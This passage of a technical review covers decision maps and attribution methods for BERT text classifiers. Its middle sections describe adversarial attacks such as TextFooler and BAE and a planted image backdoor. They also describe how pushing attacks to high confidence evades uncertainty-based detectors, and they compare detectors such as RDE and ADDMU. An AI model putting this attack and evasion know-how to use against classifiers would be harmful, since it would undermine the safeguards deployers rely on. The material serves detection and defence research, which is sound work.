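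On SST2, fine-tuned and multi-task BERT were the most similar pair, with an AUC of 0.69 and a Q_local of 0.5. For frozen BERT at λ = 1, Q_local was 0.08 with the multi-task model and 0.00 with the fine-tuned one. Q_local rose when Roberts and colleagues set λ to 0.8 for the frozen model. They see this as evidence that the discriminative distance makes the frozen representation more like that of the better model.

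They don't discuss a baseline that makes these figures look less impressive. Suppose two models make identical predictions for 250 reviews, 125 positive and 125 negative. Each model's map places the two categories far apart but arranges the reviews within each category at random, independently of the other map.

- Up to *k* = 124, all of a review's neighbours come from its own category. The two maps choose them independently from the same 124 reviews, so the share in common is *k*/124. It is 0.5 at *k* = 62 and reaches 1 at *k* = 124.
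- Beyond that, both maps also include reviews from the other category. The share drops to about 0.83 and returns to 1 when *k* covers everything.

LCMC is highest at *k* = 124, so Q_local is the average of *k*/124 up to that point, which is 0.50. The average over the whole curve is 0.70. Both averages are almost exactly the values reported for fine-tuned and multi-task BERT.

The two models could therefore score this well if they agreed only on which reviews are positive. Real models disagree about some reviews, which lowers the score, so some similarity within the categories may make up for it. But an AUC of 0.69 is no evidence of such similarity, or that the models use similar strategies to make their predictions.

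The same baseline accounts for the other comparisons. Adding predictions to the distance splits the frozen map into a positive and a negative part. These parts mostly match those on the multi-task map, because the frozen classifier labels about 80% of the reviews correctly. Q_local would therefore rise even if the discriminative distance revealed nothing else about the vectors. Roberts and colleagues also found that fine-tuned and multi-task BERT were the most similar pair on every task except RTE. The two models' accuracies differ most on RTE, so they presumably also agree on fewer predictions there.

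The difference between a Q_local of 0.08 and one of 0.00 means little. For two unrelated layouts of 250 texts, Q_local is (K_max + 1)/498, which is 0.08 if K_max happens to be 39 and rounds to 0.00 if K_max is 1. Reports of Q_local should include K_max.

Roberts and colleagues found similar curves in the original space, which is good evidence that UMAP didn't create the similarities. But the similarities may reflect only shared predictions, because fine-tuned CLS vectors form the same two groups in 768 dimensions. One could test this by computing Q_NN separately within each predicted category. Unrelated arrangements would then score *k*/124, and a higher score would show that the models also place the same positive reviews near each other.

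### Evidence from outside the maps

Zhou and Srikumar's study is a useful check on the first result because its measurements do not use dimension reduction. They used DirectProbe, which sorts labelled vectors into clusters so that each cluster contains only one label and no two clusters' convex hulls overlap. A cluster's convex hull is the smallest region without dents that contains all of its points. If there are as many clusters as labels, a linear classifier can separate the labels.

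One of their five tasks, sorting questions into 50 types, was text classification with CLS vectors, as on the maps. In BERT-base, the questions formed 162 clusters before fine-tuning and 51 afterwards, and the accuracy of a new classifier trained on the vectors rose from 85.2% to 90.4%. In the other four tasks, which label words or pairs of words, a linear classifier could separate the labels in BERT-base before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning still pushed them further apart. The same happens in the calculation with 768 numbers, where the head can already identify the category and training mainly enlarges the gap.

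Separability is not very informative for samples as small as those on the maps. A flat boundary can separate any two groups among 250 points in 768 dimensions, even if the labels are random, unless the points happen to line up in a special way. The size of the gap, or the neighbour error at λ = 1, is more informative.

Zhou and Srikumar also found that fine-tuning largely preserves the relative positions of the labels. For each layer of BERT-base, they compared the distances between all pairs of labels before and after fine-tuning, and the correlation stayed above 0.5 even in the higher layers. This is compatible with the tiny overlap between the neighbourhoods of frozen and fine-tuned BERT on SST2, because they compared distances between whole labels and ignored the arrangement within each label, whereas Q_NN compares the neighbours of single texts. For example, fine-tuning can leave nouns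 closer to pronouns than to verbs and still give every word new neighbours. Their correlation also can't be computed for SST2, which has only two categories and therefore only one distance between labels.

Their results also support mapping only held-out texts, because a map of training texts could give a wrong impression of where a fine-tuned encoder puts new ones. In the smaller BERT model for which they report this comparison, the label arrangements in the training and test sets became less similar after fine-tuning on each of the four word-level tasks. On the preposition-function task, the correlation between the two arrangements fell from 0.82 to 0.44, and accuracy dropped slightly, from 86.3% to 85.1%.

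Researchers disagree more sharply about the shape of the regions. Zhou and Srikumar describe fine-tuning as gathering each label's examples into a few clusters, ideally one. Rair and colleagues conclude that it produces separate, dented regions for each category, and that this is why linear probes often fail. In their UMAP plot, the offensive tweets form one compact cluster, but in their Mapper graph the same tweets are spread over several parts. They attribute the difference to UMAP's flattening of the data.

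Their graphs don't establish that the regions are dented. Five separate islands of offensive tweets can all lie on the same side of a flat boundary, and DirectProbe would count them as one cluster as long as no other tweets lay between them. The number of islands also depends on the settings. Rair and colleagues report that more than 50 intervals broke the graph into many disconnected pieces and that fewer than 30 hid its finer structure. Both studies can be right that fine-tuning groups texts by category. But whether a category appears as one part or several depends on the method as much as on BERT, as do the islands on a DeepView map.

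All these maps use the last layer of the encoder, which is also where most of the change happens. Zhou and Srikumar found that labels in the lower layers move only a little, and nearly all in the same directions. *Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy for self-supervised training* (2025) reports that training only the last two layers of MPNet, another 12-layer encoder, gave almost the same nearest-neighbour accuracy as training all of them. That training used no category labels, so it isn't a direct test of text classifiers. But the result suggests that a BERT classifier with only its top layers unfrozen, a common compromise between frozen and fine-tuned BERT, could have a map much like the fine-tuned one.

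Several groups use Mapper to follow these changes in more detail. TopoBERT, a tool from 2023, tracks how word vectors regroup during fine-tuning. *TopoAlign* (2026) builds on it to compare layers, training stages and models of different sizes, such as BERT-base (12 layers) and BERT-Tiny (two layers). Yan and colleagues compare graphs of fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa in the supplement to their paper. These graphs avoid the distortions of projecting onto a plane, but they have no background and so don't show what a classifier would predict for points between the texts.

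Roberts and colleagues mapped only BERT-base and left other language models to future work. Rair and colleagues repeated their own analysis on several other encoders and found the same pattern, with nearly pure predictions in every region and the largest gap between predictions and labels for disputed tweets. Maps of those encoders after fine-tuning would therefore probably also be orderly at λ = 1.

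In principle, the DeepView procedure applies unchanged to a newer encoder such as ModernBERT. It would also apply to a generative model that classifies by answering "positive" or "negative". The vector would be the one from which the model predicts its next token, and the head would be the output layer, restricted to the two answer words. In most such models this layer is linear, so the warning about islands on maps of fine-tuned BERT would apply to their maps too.

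## Searching a map for attacked and unusual inputs

People can also search a decision map for individual texts that the classifier handles badly. Some are unusual by accident, for example because of typing errors. Others come from adversarial attacks, which alter a text to mislead the classifier without changing its meaning to a human reader.

Pale areas are a sensible place to start because of how most attack programs work. TextFooler, a widely used one, replaces important words with synonyms and stops as soon as the predicted category changes. Most attacked texts therefore end up just across the decision boundary, where the classifier is unsure, as Yin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ADDMU*, point out. A search can go as follows:

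1. Zoom in on the largest pale area.
2. Open the text where the background is palest, read it and continue towards the stronger colours.
3. Read the circled texts as well, since their predictions differ from the background. A circle can also be an error of the inverse map, so check the text's own class probabilities.
4. When a suspicious text turns up, read its neighbours.

### One attacked review among 5,000

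Roberts and colleagues tried such a search on film reviews, using only the paleness of the background. They chose a negative review from the benchmark in *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), where an attack had added a random, meaningless web address to it. Wang, Xu and colleagues had built the benchmark by altering sentences from GLUE's validation sets and keeping attacks that fooled three different models. Roberts and colleagues mapped the review with 5,000 ordinary SST2 reviews, using multi-task BERT and λ = 1.

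The map had two noticeably pale areas, one in each category's region. Roberts and colleagues zoomed in on the one that looked larger. The background was palest on the left, so they opened the texts from left to right. The fifth text was the attacked review. Nearby they also found a review with noise that resembled a typo-based attack, although it was part of the original SST2 data.

Someone who opened five texts at random would have had a 0.1% chance of finding the attacked review, so the map probably helped. But one successful search for one text is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 2.5% and 100%. Adversarial GLUE lists 320 SST2 texts with distractions of this kind, mostly random web addresses and user names. Repeating the search with all of them would have estimated the success rate to within about six percentage points.

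Roberts and colleagues also don't give a proper false-alarm count. They opened four harmless reviews before the attacked one, and could stop there because they had planted only one attacked review. A real user doesn't know how many attacked texts there are, so the total number of texts in the pale areas matters more than those four.

This search was also easier than a real one, partly because the model had already trained on most of the 5,000 reviews. That training probably left the pale areas emptier. On 5,000 new reviews, a model with 91% accuracy would make about 450 errors, and many of the misclassified reviews would probably appear in the pale areas along with the attacked one.

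The attack was also easy to recognise. A reader notices a random web address immediately, and searching the text for "http" would probably have found it without a classifier. By contrast, a review in which TextFooler has replaced two words with synonyms may just look clumsy.

The map doesn't establish that the web address put the review in the pale area. The classifier may have been unsure about the original review too. Mapping both versions would have settled this, because the distance between their CLS vectors and the change in probability would show the address's effect.

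### The two image cases

Schulz and colleagues had already used DeepView on manipulated images. They altered an image of a ship using the sign of the network's gradient, a standard way to find small changes that make a network misclassify an image. They then mapped it with 300 ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, and it lay in a small "car" region inside the "ship" region.

Schulz and colleagues knew which picture they had altered and marked it with a larger symbol, so this case shows how to inspect an attack but not how to find one. Their network was 91.7% accurate, so a random sample of 300 images would contain about 25 ordinary errors that could distract someone searching for an attack. Pockets can also arise without an attack. In another pocket-like spot, the inverse map produced a ship below an intensely blue area, and the researchers suggest that the blue may have caused the wrong prediction.

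Finding the backdoor on the Fashion-MNIST map was closer to a real search. Schulz and colleagues had planted it by adding a small pattern to some training images from one category and relabelling them as another. The network still classified 90% of the clean test images correctly, so its accuracy didn't reveal the backdoor. They then mapped 600 test images, 20 of which had the pattern. They found the right area because some trousers and bags were unexpectedly close together, and they could see the pattern in the images from the inverse map.

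This last step has no direct equivalent for text, because there is no sentence to read at a position between the dots. The backdoor could have been found without this step by opening the 20 real images, because the inverse map only mixes the mapped images and could show the pattern only if some of them had it. With text, a user could compare word counts in a suspicious group with those in the rest of the sample, which would probably expose a trigger word that the group shares. The generated images are harder to replace for the ship pocket, where they showed how the network treats pictures close to the altered one.

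### Sorting by uncertainty

A simpler way to find uncertain texts is to sort them by the probability of the predicted category, lowest first. With two categories, this gives the same order as sorting by entropy, which determines how pale the map's background is. Sorting also uses each text's actual probabilities, while the background relies on an approximate inverse map. Once the classifier has run, sorting 5,000 reviews is almost instant, and two people will get the same list. Roberts and colleagues don't report where the attacked review would have ranked.

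Yin and colleagues measured how well this sorting works for BERT on SST2. When they set the threshold so that 10% of ordinary texts caused a false alarm, the sorting caught 64.0% of TextFooler's attacks. At that rate, 5,000 ordinary reviews would cause 500 false alarms. The map search had four, a rate of 0.08%, so the figures can't be compared directly.

An attacker can defeat both the sorted list and the search for pale areas by continuing to change a text after it crosses the boundary. Yin and colleagues made TextFooler continue until the classifier gave the wrong category a probability of at least 90%, so that the classifier was about as confident on average about attacked reviews as about ordinary ones. Sorting then caught only 31.2% of the attacked reviews. With BAE, an attack that uses a BERT-like model to suggest replacement words, the share caught fell from 45.1% to 12.8%, hardly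 better than picking texts at random.

On a map, such a review lies in a strongly coloured area. If its true label is known, its dot stands out because its colour differs from the area around it, but so does the dot of every ordinary confident error. New texts usually have no label, so nothing on the map distinguishes the attacked one.

### Detectors that look at the encoder

Other detectors look for signs of an attack that the final probabilities don't show. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, proposed RDE (robust density estimation), which flags texts whose vectors lie in sparsely populated parts of the encoder's space. It compresses the 768 numbers per text to 100 and fits a bell-shaped distribution to each category's training texts, leaving out outliers that would distort it. A new text is suspicious if its density

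exp(−½ (*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ))

is low, where *z* is the text's compressed vector, μ is the category's average and Σ describes how far its texts spread in each direction. The formula leaves out a scaling factor for each category.

A UMAP layout largely hides how isolated a text is, because UMAP adapts its distance scale to local crowding. A text far from all others in the original space can therefore end up inside a cluster on the map.

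With BERT, RDE caught 96.6% of TextFooler's attacks on IMDB, a set of long film reviews, but only 66.1% on SST2, again with 10% false alarms. Yoo and colleagues suspect that review length explains the gap, because the median review has 161 words in IMDB and 16 in SST2. *Adaptive Attack Detection in Text Classification* (2023), citing 2017 work by Feinman and colleagues, says that density also fails when an attacked input lies close to the wrong category or in a pocket. The ship on the CIFAR-10 map may be such a case.

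ADDMU, the detector by Yin and colleagues, tests how stable a prediction is. It runs the classifier 10 times with some of its internal connections randomly switched off and measures how much the probabilities vary. It also runs the classifier on 100 copies of the text with random words masked and measures how far the probability of the original prediction falls. A text is suspicious if these two values are unusually high for an ordinary text.

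A newer detector, *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), needs no access to the encoder. It uses ELECTRA, a language model trained to spot replaced words, to pick the five most suspicious tokens. It then masks those tokens and treats a large change in the classifier's confidence as a sign of an attack.

The table gives the share of TextFooler's attacks on BERT that each method caught at a 10% false-alarm rate. "Confident" means that the attack continued until the probability reached at least 90%. The RTD-Guard figure is from Zhu and colleagues, and the rest are from Yin and colleagues. The two studies have similar figures for RDE (95.8% and 96.0%) on AG News, a set of news texts in four categories.

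| Method | SST2 | SST2, confident | AG News | AG News, confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting by probability | 64.0% | 31.2% | 95.2% | 82.0% |
| RDE | 62.9% | 31.9% | 96.0% | 71.9% |
| ADDMU | 67.1% | 62.0% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| RTD-Guard | – | – | 97.5% | – |

The elaborate methods detect ordinary attacks barely better than sorting does. Zhu and colleagues leave sorting out of their comparison, so their results may overstate the need for the newer detectors. They also used attacks that stop at the decision boundary. RTD-Guard might do worse on SST2, because masking five tokens there removes about a third of a typical review and could change the prediction for harmless texts too.

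ADDMU has a clear advantage on confident attacks. Yoo and colleagues had found a smaller effect of stronger attacks on RDE, but they measured it by AUC, the probability that a random attacked text looks more suspicious than a random ordinary one. In the SST2 tests by Yin and colleagues, RDE's AUC fell only from 86.5% to 81.5%, while the share of attacks it caught fell by half. The share caught is more relevant to someone who can read only the most suspicious texts.

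In *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, Tuck and Verma (2025) examine the encoder's vectors directly. They represent each text by the average of its token vectors instead of the CLS vector, then mask its 20 most important words one at a time and measure how far the vector moves. The average cosine distance was 0.028 for attacked texts and 0.014 for ordinary ones. They then train a small network to recognise attacks from these movements.

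GPS classified between 75.5% and 96.8% of texts correctly across three datasets, three attacks and two encoders related to BERT. But it needs attacked texts for training and doesn't always transfer to new attacks. When trained on a typo attack, it had an F1 score of 0.94 on that attack but 0.65 on one that replaces whole words. None of these tests included added web addresses, so it's unclear how the detectors would have done on the review that Roberts and colleagues found.

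Some apparent misses are not really misses, because the attack changed the text's correct label. Yin and colleagues asked people to relabel attacked SST2 reviews and found that BAE had often changed the sentiment, for example by turning "a bright sheen" into "a bad sheen". This was true of 60% of the BAE attacks that ADDMU missed and 14% of those it caught. A person who reads the texts can identify such cases, whether they found the texts through a map or a list.

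### What a map adds to a ranked list

A ranked list is better for finding single uncertain texts, because it is quicker and more precise and its detection rates have been measured. But a map can reveal groups. If 20 unusual reviews are scattered through a list of 5,000, a reader may never notice that they have something in common. On a map they may form a visible cluster, as the backdoored bags did. Sorting by uncertainty could miss such a group, because the classifier can be fully confident about it if it was trained on the wrong answer.

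Neighbours are useful too, but finding them doesn't require a map. A list of the nearest CLS vectors by cosine distance might also have included the noisy review near the attacked one, and would avoid UMAP's distortions. A map is more useful when the searcher doesn't yet have a suspicious text to start from.

A user can easily combine the two approaches by ranking the texts with a detector, highlighting the top 50 on the map and reading a few from each cluster that appears. Yin and colleagues plotted texts by ADDMU's two measures, so position has a fixed meaning, unlike in a UMAP layout. Ordinary texts gather in the bottom left corner, and attacked ones tend to lie further up or to the right.

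Researchers could test whether a map helps by giving some people a map and others a ranked list of the same texts, without telling either group how many attacks there are or what kind. Comparing how many texts each person opens per attack found would directly measure how much the map helps.

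## Explaining a single prediction, and how the answer differs from a map

A map or a ranked list can help someone find a suspicious review, but neither shows which words produced the prediction. Attribution methods score each word or token in a single text by its contribution to the prediction.

Roberts and colleagues illustrate the web-address attack with the sentence "I do not like this movie" followed by a random address. Suppose a BERT classifier gives this text a 0.55 probability of being negative. Someone then runs the classifier on shorter versions that lack "not", "like" or the address but keep the other four words. The probabilities of "negative" below are invented.

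| Words kept | Without the address | With the address |
|---|---|---|
| Neither "not" nor "like" | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| "not" | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| "like" | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.55 |

The effect of each part depends on the others. Adding "like" lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.20 when "not" is missing, but raises it from 0.70 to 0.90 when "not" is present. Adding the address makes little difference to most versions, but lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.55 when both "not" and "like" are present. An attribution method has to reduce these effects to three scores, and there are several reasonable ways to do it.

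### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates the classifier around one text with a simple weighted sum. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure:

1. Make many versions of the text by deleting random words.
2. Run the classifier on each version and record the probability.
3. Give each version a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original text (cosine distance, for example) and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
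4. Fit a linear model *g*, which adds up a constant and one coefficient for each word that is present. The fit minimises the sum of weight · (*f* − *g*)² over all versions, where *f* is the classifier's probability. To keep the result readable, LIME limits the number of words with a coefficient.
5. Report the coefficients as the words' scores.

The example has only eight versions, so a program can use all of them. If σ is 0.25 and the distance depends only on the three parts, the complete text has a weight of 1, versions missing one part have about 0.58, versions missing two have 0.06, and the version missing all three has almost 0. With these weights, the fitted scores are 0.41 for "not", −0.04 for "like" and −0.29 for the address. If all eight versions are weighted equally, the scores are 0.36, −0.11 and −0.14. The choice of σ alone can therefore halve the score of the address.

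A weighted sum also can't represent a word whose effect reverses after "not". The equal-weight model predicts 0.70 for the sentence without the address, but the classifier gives 0.90. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a program can measure such errors on the sampled versions and report them with the explanation.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to a broad class of attribution methods under the name SHAP. The idea is to add the parts of the text one at a time, note how much each changes the prediction, and average over every possible order. For *n* parts, the score of part *i* is

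φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *v*(S with *i*) − *v*(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S of the other parts, |S| is the number of parts in S, and *v* is the classifier's probability when only those parts are present. The calculation for "not" follows.

| Parts already present | Probability before and after adding "not" | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 → 0.70 | 0.20 | 1/3 |
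| "like" | 0.20 → 0.90 | 0.70 | 1/6 |
| Address | 0.45 → 0.60 | 0.15 | 1/6 |
| "like" and address | 0.15 → 0.55 | 0.40 | 1/3 |

The weighted sum is 0.342. The same calculation gives −0.133 for "like" and −0.158 for the address. The three scores add up to 0.05, which equals the difference between the complete text (0.55) and the version without any of the three parts (0.50).

Lundberg and Lee show that no other additive method has three desirable properties at once. The scores add up to the prediction, a part that is absent gets a score of zero, and a part's score never falls if the classifier changes so that the part contributes at least as much in every context. They also found a direct link to LIME. If *k* of the *n* parts are present and LIME's distance weights are replaced by

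(*n* − 1) / [ C(*n*, *k*) · *k* · (*n* − *k*) ]

the regression returns the Shapley values. C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* parts. The weight is infinite for the complete and the empty version, which forces the model to match both exactly. In the example the other six versions each have a weight of 1/3, and the fit gives 0.342, −0.133 and −0.158 again.

The same eight probabilities therefore lead to quite different scores, depending on the rule:

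| Rule | "not" | "like" | Address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one part from the complete text | 0.40 | −0.05 | −0.35 |
| LIME, σ = 0.25 | 0.41 | −0.04 | −0.29 |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.36 | −0.11 | −0.14 |
| Shapley values | 0.34 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

All of these values are calculated correctly. The value −0.35 measures what the attack did to this sentence, because removing the address brings the probability back to 0.90. The Shapley value is closer to zero because it also counts the address's effect in fragments such as "I do this movie", where the address hardly matters.

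The program must also define what it means for a word to be absent. It can delete the word, replace it with BERT's mask token, or substitute words from other texts and average the results. Each option gives different probabilities and so different scores.

Exact Shapley values soon take too long to compute, because the number of subsets doubles with every added word. A review of 16 words has 65,536 subsets, and one of 161 words has about 3 × 10^48. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard in general, so no efficient algorithm is likely to exist for all cases. In practice, programs estimate the values from a sample of subsets or orders.

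### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients don't remove any words. The method gradually turns a neutral input, called the baseline, into the actual text and adds up how strongly the prediction responds along the way. It works on the embeddings that go into BERT's first layer, where each token is a vector of 768 numbers. If **x** is the list of a text's token vectors, **b** the baseline and *m* the number of steps, token *i* has the score

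(*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) · (1/*m*) Σ ∇ᵢ F(**b** + (*k*/*m*)(**x** − **b**))

The sum runs from *k* = 1 to *m*. F is the classifier's output, and ∇ᵢ F is its gradient with respect to the token's 768 numbers. The dot means multiplying two lists of 768 numbers entry by entry and adding the results, which gives one score per token.

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) use a small example to explain why the gradient at the actual input isn't enough. A function rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit for the output of 1. With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 along the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. A very confident classifier has the same problem, since its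 probability hardly responds to small changes in the input.

As with Shapley values, the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline's prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of this difference, and they recommend checking the sum every time. They applied the method to a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need. The method correctly highlighted "how many" for numerical questions, but it also showed that the network treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

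The eight probabilities in the example aren't enough to calculate integrated gradients, which depend on how the classifier responds to vectors between the baseline and the text. Two classifiers could give the same eight probabilities and still have different scores. Like most grid points on a map, these in-between vectors don't correspond to any text. *XAI-Units* (2025), a set of tests for attribution methods, gives this as a reason the straight path may be unsuitable for language.

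The user chooses the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend vectors of zeros for text, and other researchers use the mask or padding token. *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) proposes a point on the decision boundary.

Even with the same baseline, integrated gradients and Shapley values can differ. For a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both, integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values give half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. They had argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its kind with certain properties, but other researchers found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*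 (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) repaired the argument with four new sets of conditions.

### Attention weights and relevance propagation

Attention weights require no extra computation because BERT already calculates them for each prediction, but they show only part of how information reaches that prediction. They set how much information each token takes from every other token, and BERT-base has 12 sets of them in each of its 12 layers. Each layer also passes on a token's own vector and transforms it. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) compared attention weights with Shapley interaction values, which measure the joint effect of two words. In a preliminary test on a few sentences, the correlations were weak and inconsistent. Shapley values built from attention and gradients did better and were competitive with ordinary SHAP.

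Relevance propagation divides the output score among the neurons of the layer below, then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the tokens. Newer versions such as AttnLRP have special rules for attention. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) describes them as splitting a prediction into contributions from the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer. These versions follow the network's internal structure more closely than LIME does. But Sundararajan and colleagues showed that the original form of relevance propagation can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function.

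### Two answers for the same sentence

On a map, the sentence with the web address is one dot. A probability of 0.55 has 99% of the maximum entropy, so if the background is accurate, the dot lies in an almost white area. Nearby dots are texts with similar CLS vectors. They might include other attacked reviews or honest but mixed reviews, and reading them shows what kind of text the classifier treats like this one.

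The Shapley explanation starts from 0.50, adds 0.342 for "not", and subtracts 0.133 for "like" and 0.158 for the address. Unlike the map, it shows that the address is a reason for the low confidence, but it doesn't show whether this is an isolated case or one of 200.

Ribeiro and colleagues give an example where the words matter more. Their classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism category. A map of this classifier would probably have shown two distinct regions and no sign of the problem, unless someone read the posts and noticed the headers.

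| | Decision map | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Unit explained | A set of texts and the space around them | One prediction for one text |
| Part of the model tested | The head, at grid points | The whole network, from tokens to probability |
| Sample of data | Always needed, and it shapes the layout | Often unnecessary |
| Runs of the encoder | One per text | Dozens to thousands per text |
| Typical error | Wrong colour, false neighbours or a false gap | A high score for a word that doesn't matter, or a low one for a word that does |

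A map tests only the head because it starts from CLS vectors. One could also apply attribution to the head alone, which would be easy for a linear head. If we treat the 768 numbers in a CLS vector as independent, Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models gives each one a Shapley value equal to its weight times its difference from its average. But a score for the 412th number isn't useful to a reader. To score words, the method has to go through the encoder, which takes a lot of computation and makes the results hard to verify.

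LIME needs only the text and the classifier, while integrated gradients also need a baseline. Shapley values need a sample of data if the method handles absent words by averaging over other texts. Adding other texts to the analysis doesn't change the attributions for one text, though it can move the dots on a map.

Inspecting many texts takes less computation with a map than with explanations of single predictions. Mapping 250 reviews takes 250 encoder runs, whereas LIME with 1,000 versions per review would take 250,000, and integrated gradients with 100 steps would take 25,000 gradient calculations. LIME has the advantage for a single suspicious review, because it can be applied immediately, while a map first requires a collection of texts.

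Errors are also easier to detect in a map than in an explanation of a single prediction. For a map, the Q_data score reveals wrong background colours at the dots. No such check exists for a Shapley value of −0.158, because a neural network contains no list of true contributions to compare it with. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that an odd-looking attribution may be the fault of the model, the altered inputs or the attribution method. They found no experiment that could separate the three, so they turned to mathematical requirements.

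In *The Role of Interactive Visualization in Explaining (Large) NLP Models*, Brath, Keim and colleagues (2023) recommend interactive graphics for open-ended exploration and simple displays, such as highlighted text, for well-defined goals. They add that graphics rarely help to confirm a hypothesis quantitatively. Their advice fits maps and single-prediction explanations fairly well, except that highlighted words can also be wrong.

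### Planted shortcuts

An attribution is faithful if it reflects what drove the prediction. It can be plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, without being faithful. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested faithfulness by training classifiers for which they knew the most important tokens.

The researchers invented tokens that appear in no real text and added examples in which these tokens determined the label, giving BERT a shortcut to learn. The added examples made each dataset 20% larger. In the simplest case, a single token determined the label. In another, the token counted only if a second token was present, and in a third, the order of two tokens decided the label. To confirm that BERT had learned the shortcut, they tested it on texts where nothing else predicted the label. It got at least 99.7% right, while models trained without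 the shortcuts got 50%.

They then measured precision, the share of shortcut tokens that a method ranked at the top. The averages cover all three shortcuts on SST2, the longer IMDB reviews and a set of toxic comments.

| Method, applied to BERT | SST2, one token | SST2, token in context | SST2, ordered pair | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
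| LIME, 3,000 versions | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.36 |

The simplest method, which takes the gradient at the actual text and measures its length for each token, worked best and was nearly perfect at finding the tokens. Some researchers had dismissed it because a length has no sign, so it can't show whether a token pushed the prediction towards "negative" or away from it.

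Some details that users rarely see had large effects. Averaging the 768 values in a token's gradient, instead of taking the vector's length, reduced precision to about 0.4. LIME usually worked better when deleted words were replaced with BERT's token for unknown words rather than its mask token. Bastings and colleagues suspect that this is because the mask token doesn't appear during fine-tuning. Increasing the steps for integrated gradients from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

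The ranking is specific to BERT. For the LSTM, an older type of network, gradient length found only about half of the tokens in most tests with two-token shortcuts, while integrated gradients did much better. The results also come from a single training run per model, and Shapley values weren't tested. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) objects that a token that always determines the label is an extreme case, and builds a dataset with weaker shortcuts whose effect is known. A method that finds the extreme kind may well miss a token that only makes a label more likely, such as the web address in the example.

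XAI-Units used a similar idea on larger language models fine-tuned to react to known triggers. The two methods that worked best were deleting one feature at a time and sampling Shapley values, though Shapley sampling took about ten times as long as the other methods. Methods that fit a linear model, including LIME, did worse but still gave reasonable scores. The strong result for simple deletion is encouraging because it is also the easiest method to explain to a user.

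### Disagreement between methods

On one film review, Bastings and colleagues found that gradient length gave the name "eastwood" the highest score of all tokens, LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. A developer who suspects that the classifier relies on actors' names could find evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

Such conflicts are common. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) used LIME and integrated gradients to rank the same sets of explanations for 10,880 questions. The two methods ranked the same explanation first only about 20% of the time.

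Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues examined when attribution methods agree. They used DeBERTa-v3, a newer relative of BERT, to sort medical abstracts into five categories, and compared the 20 highest-scoring tokens from SHAP, LIME and three other methods. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of tokens two lists share divided by the number that appear in at least one. Two lists with ten tokens in common score 10/30, or 0.33. Agreement was strong in clear-cut categories and dropped markedly when the model was uncertain. A second attribution method is therefore most likely to give a different answer for the texts people find in a map's pale areas, where the model is uncertain.

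High agreement between methods doesn't prove that they are faithful either. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP, integrated gradients and simpler methods with the measured effects of switching off or strengthening a language model's internal features. The methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80 but poorly with the measured effects. They could detect sentiment that the researchers had inserted into a text (an AUC of 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing) but couldn't locate deletions (0.52). The experiment scored internal features instead of words, so it is only indirect evidence about BERT. The failure with deletions should also apply to methods that score words, because they can't highlight a word that is no longer there.

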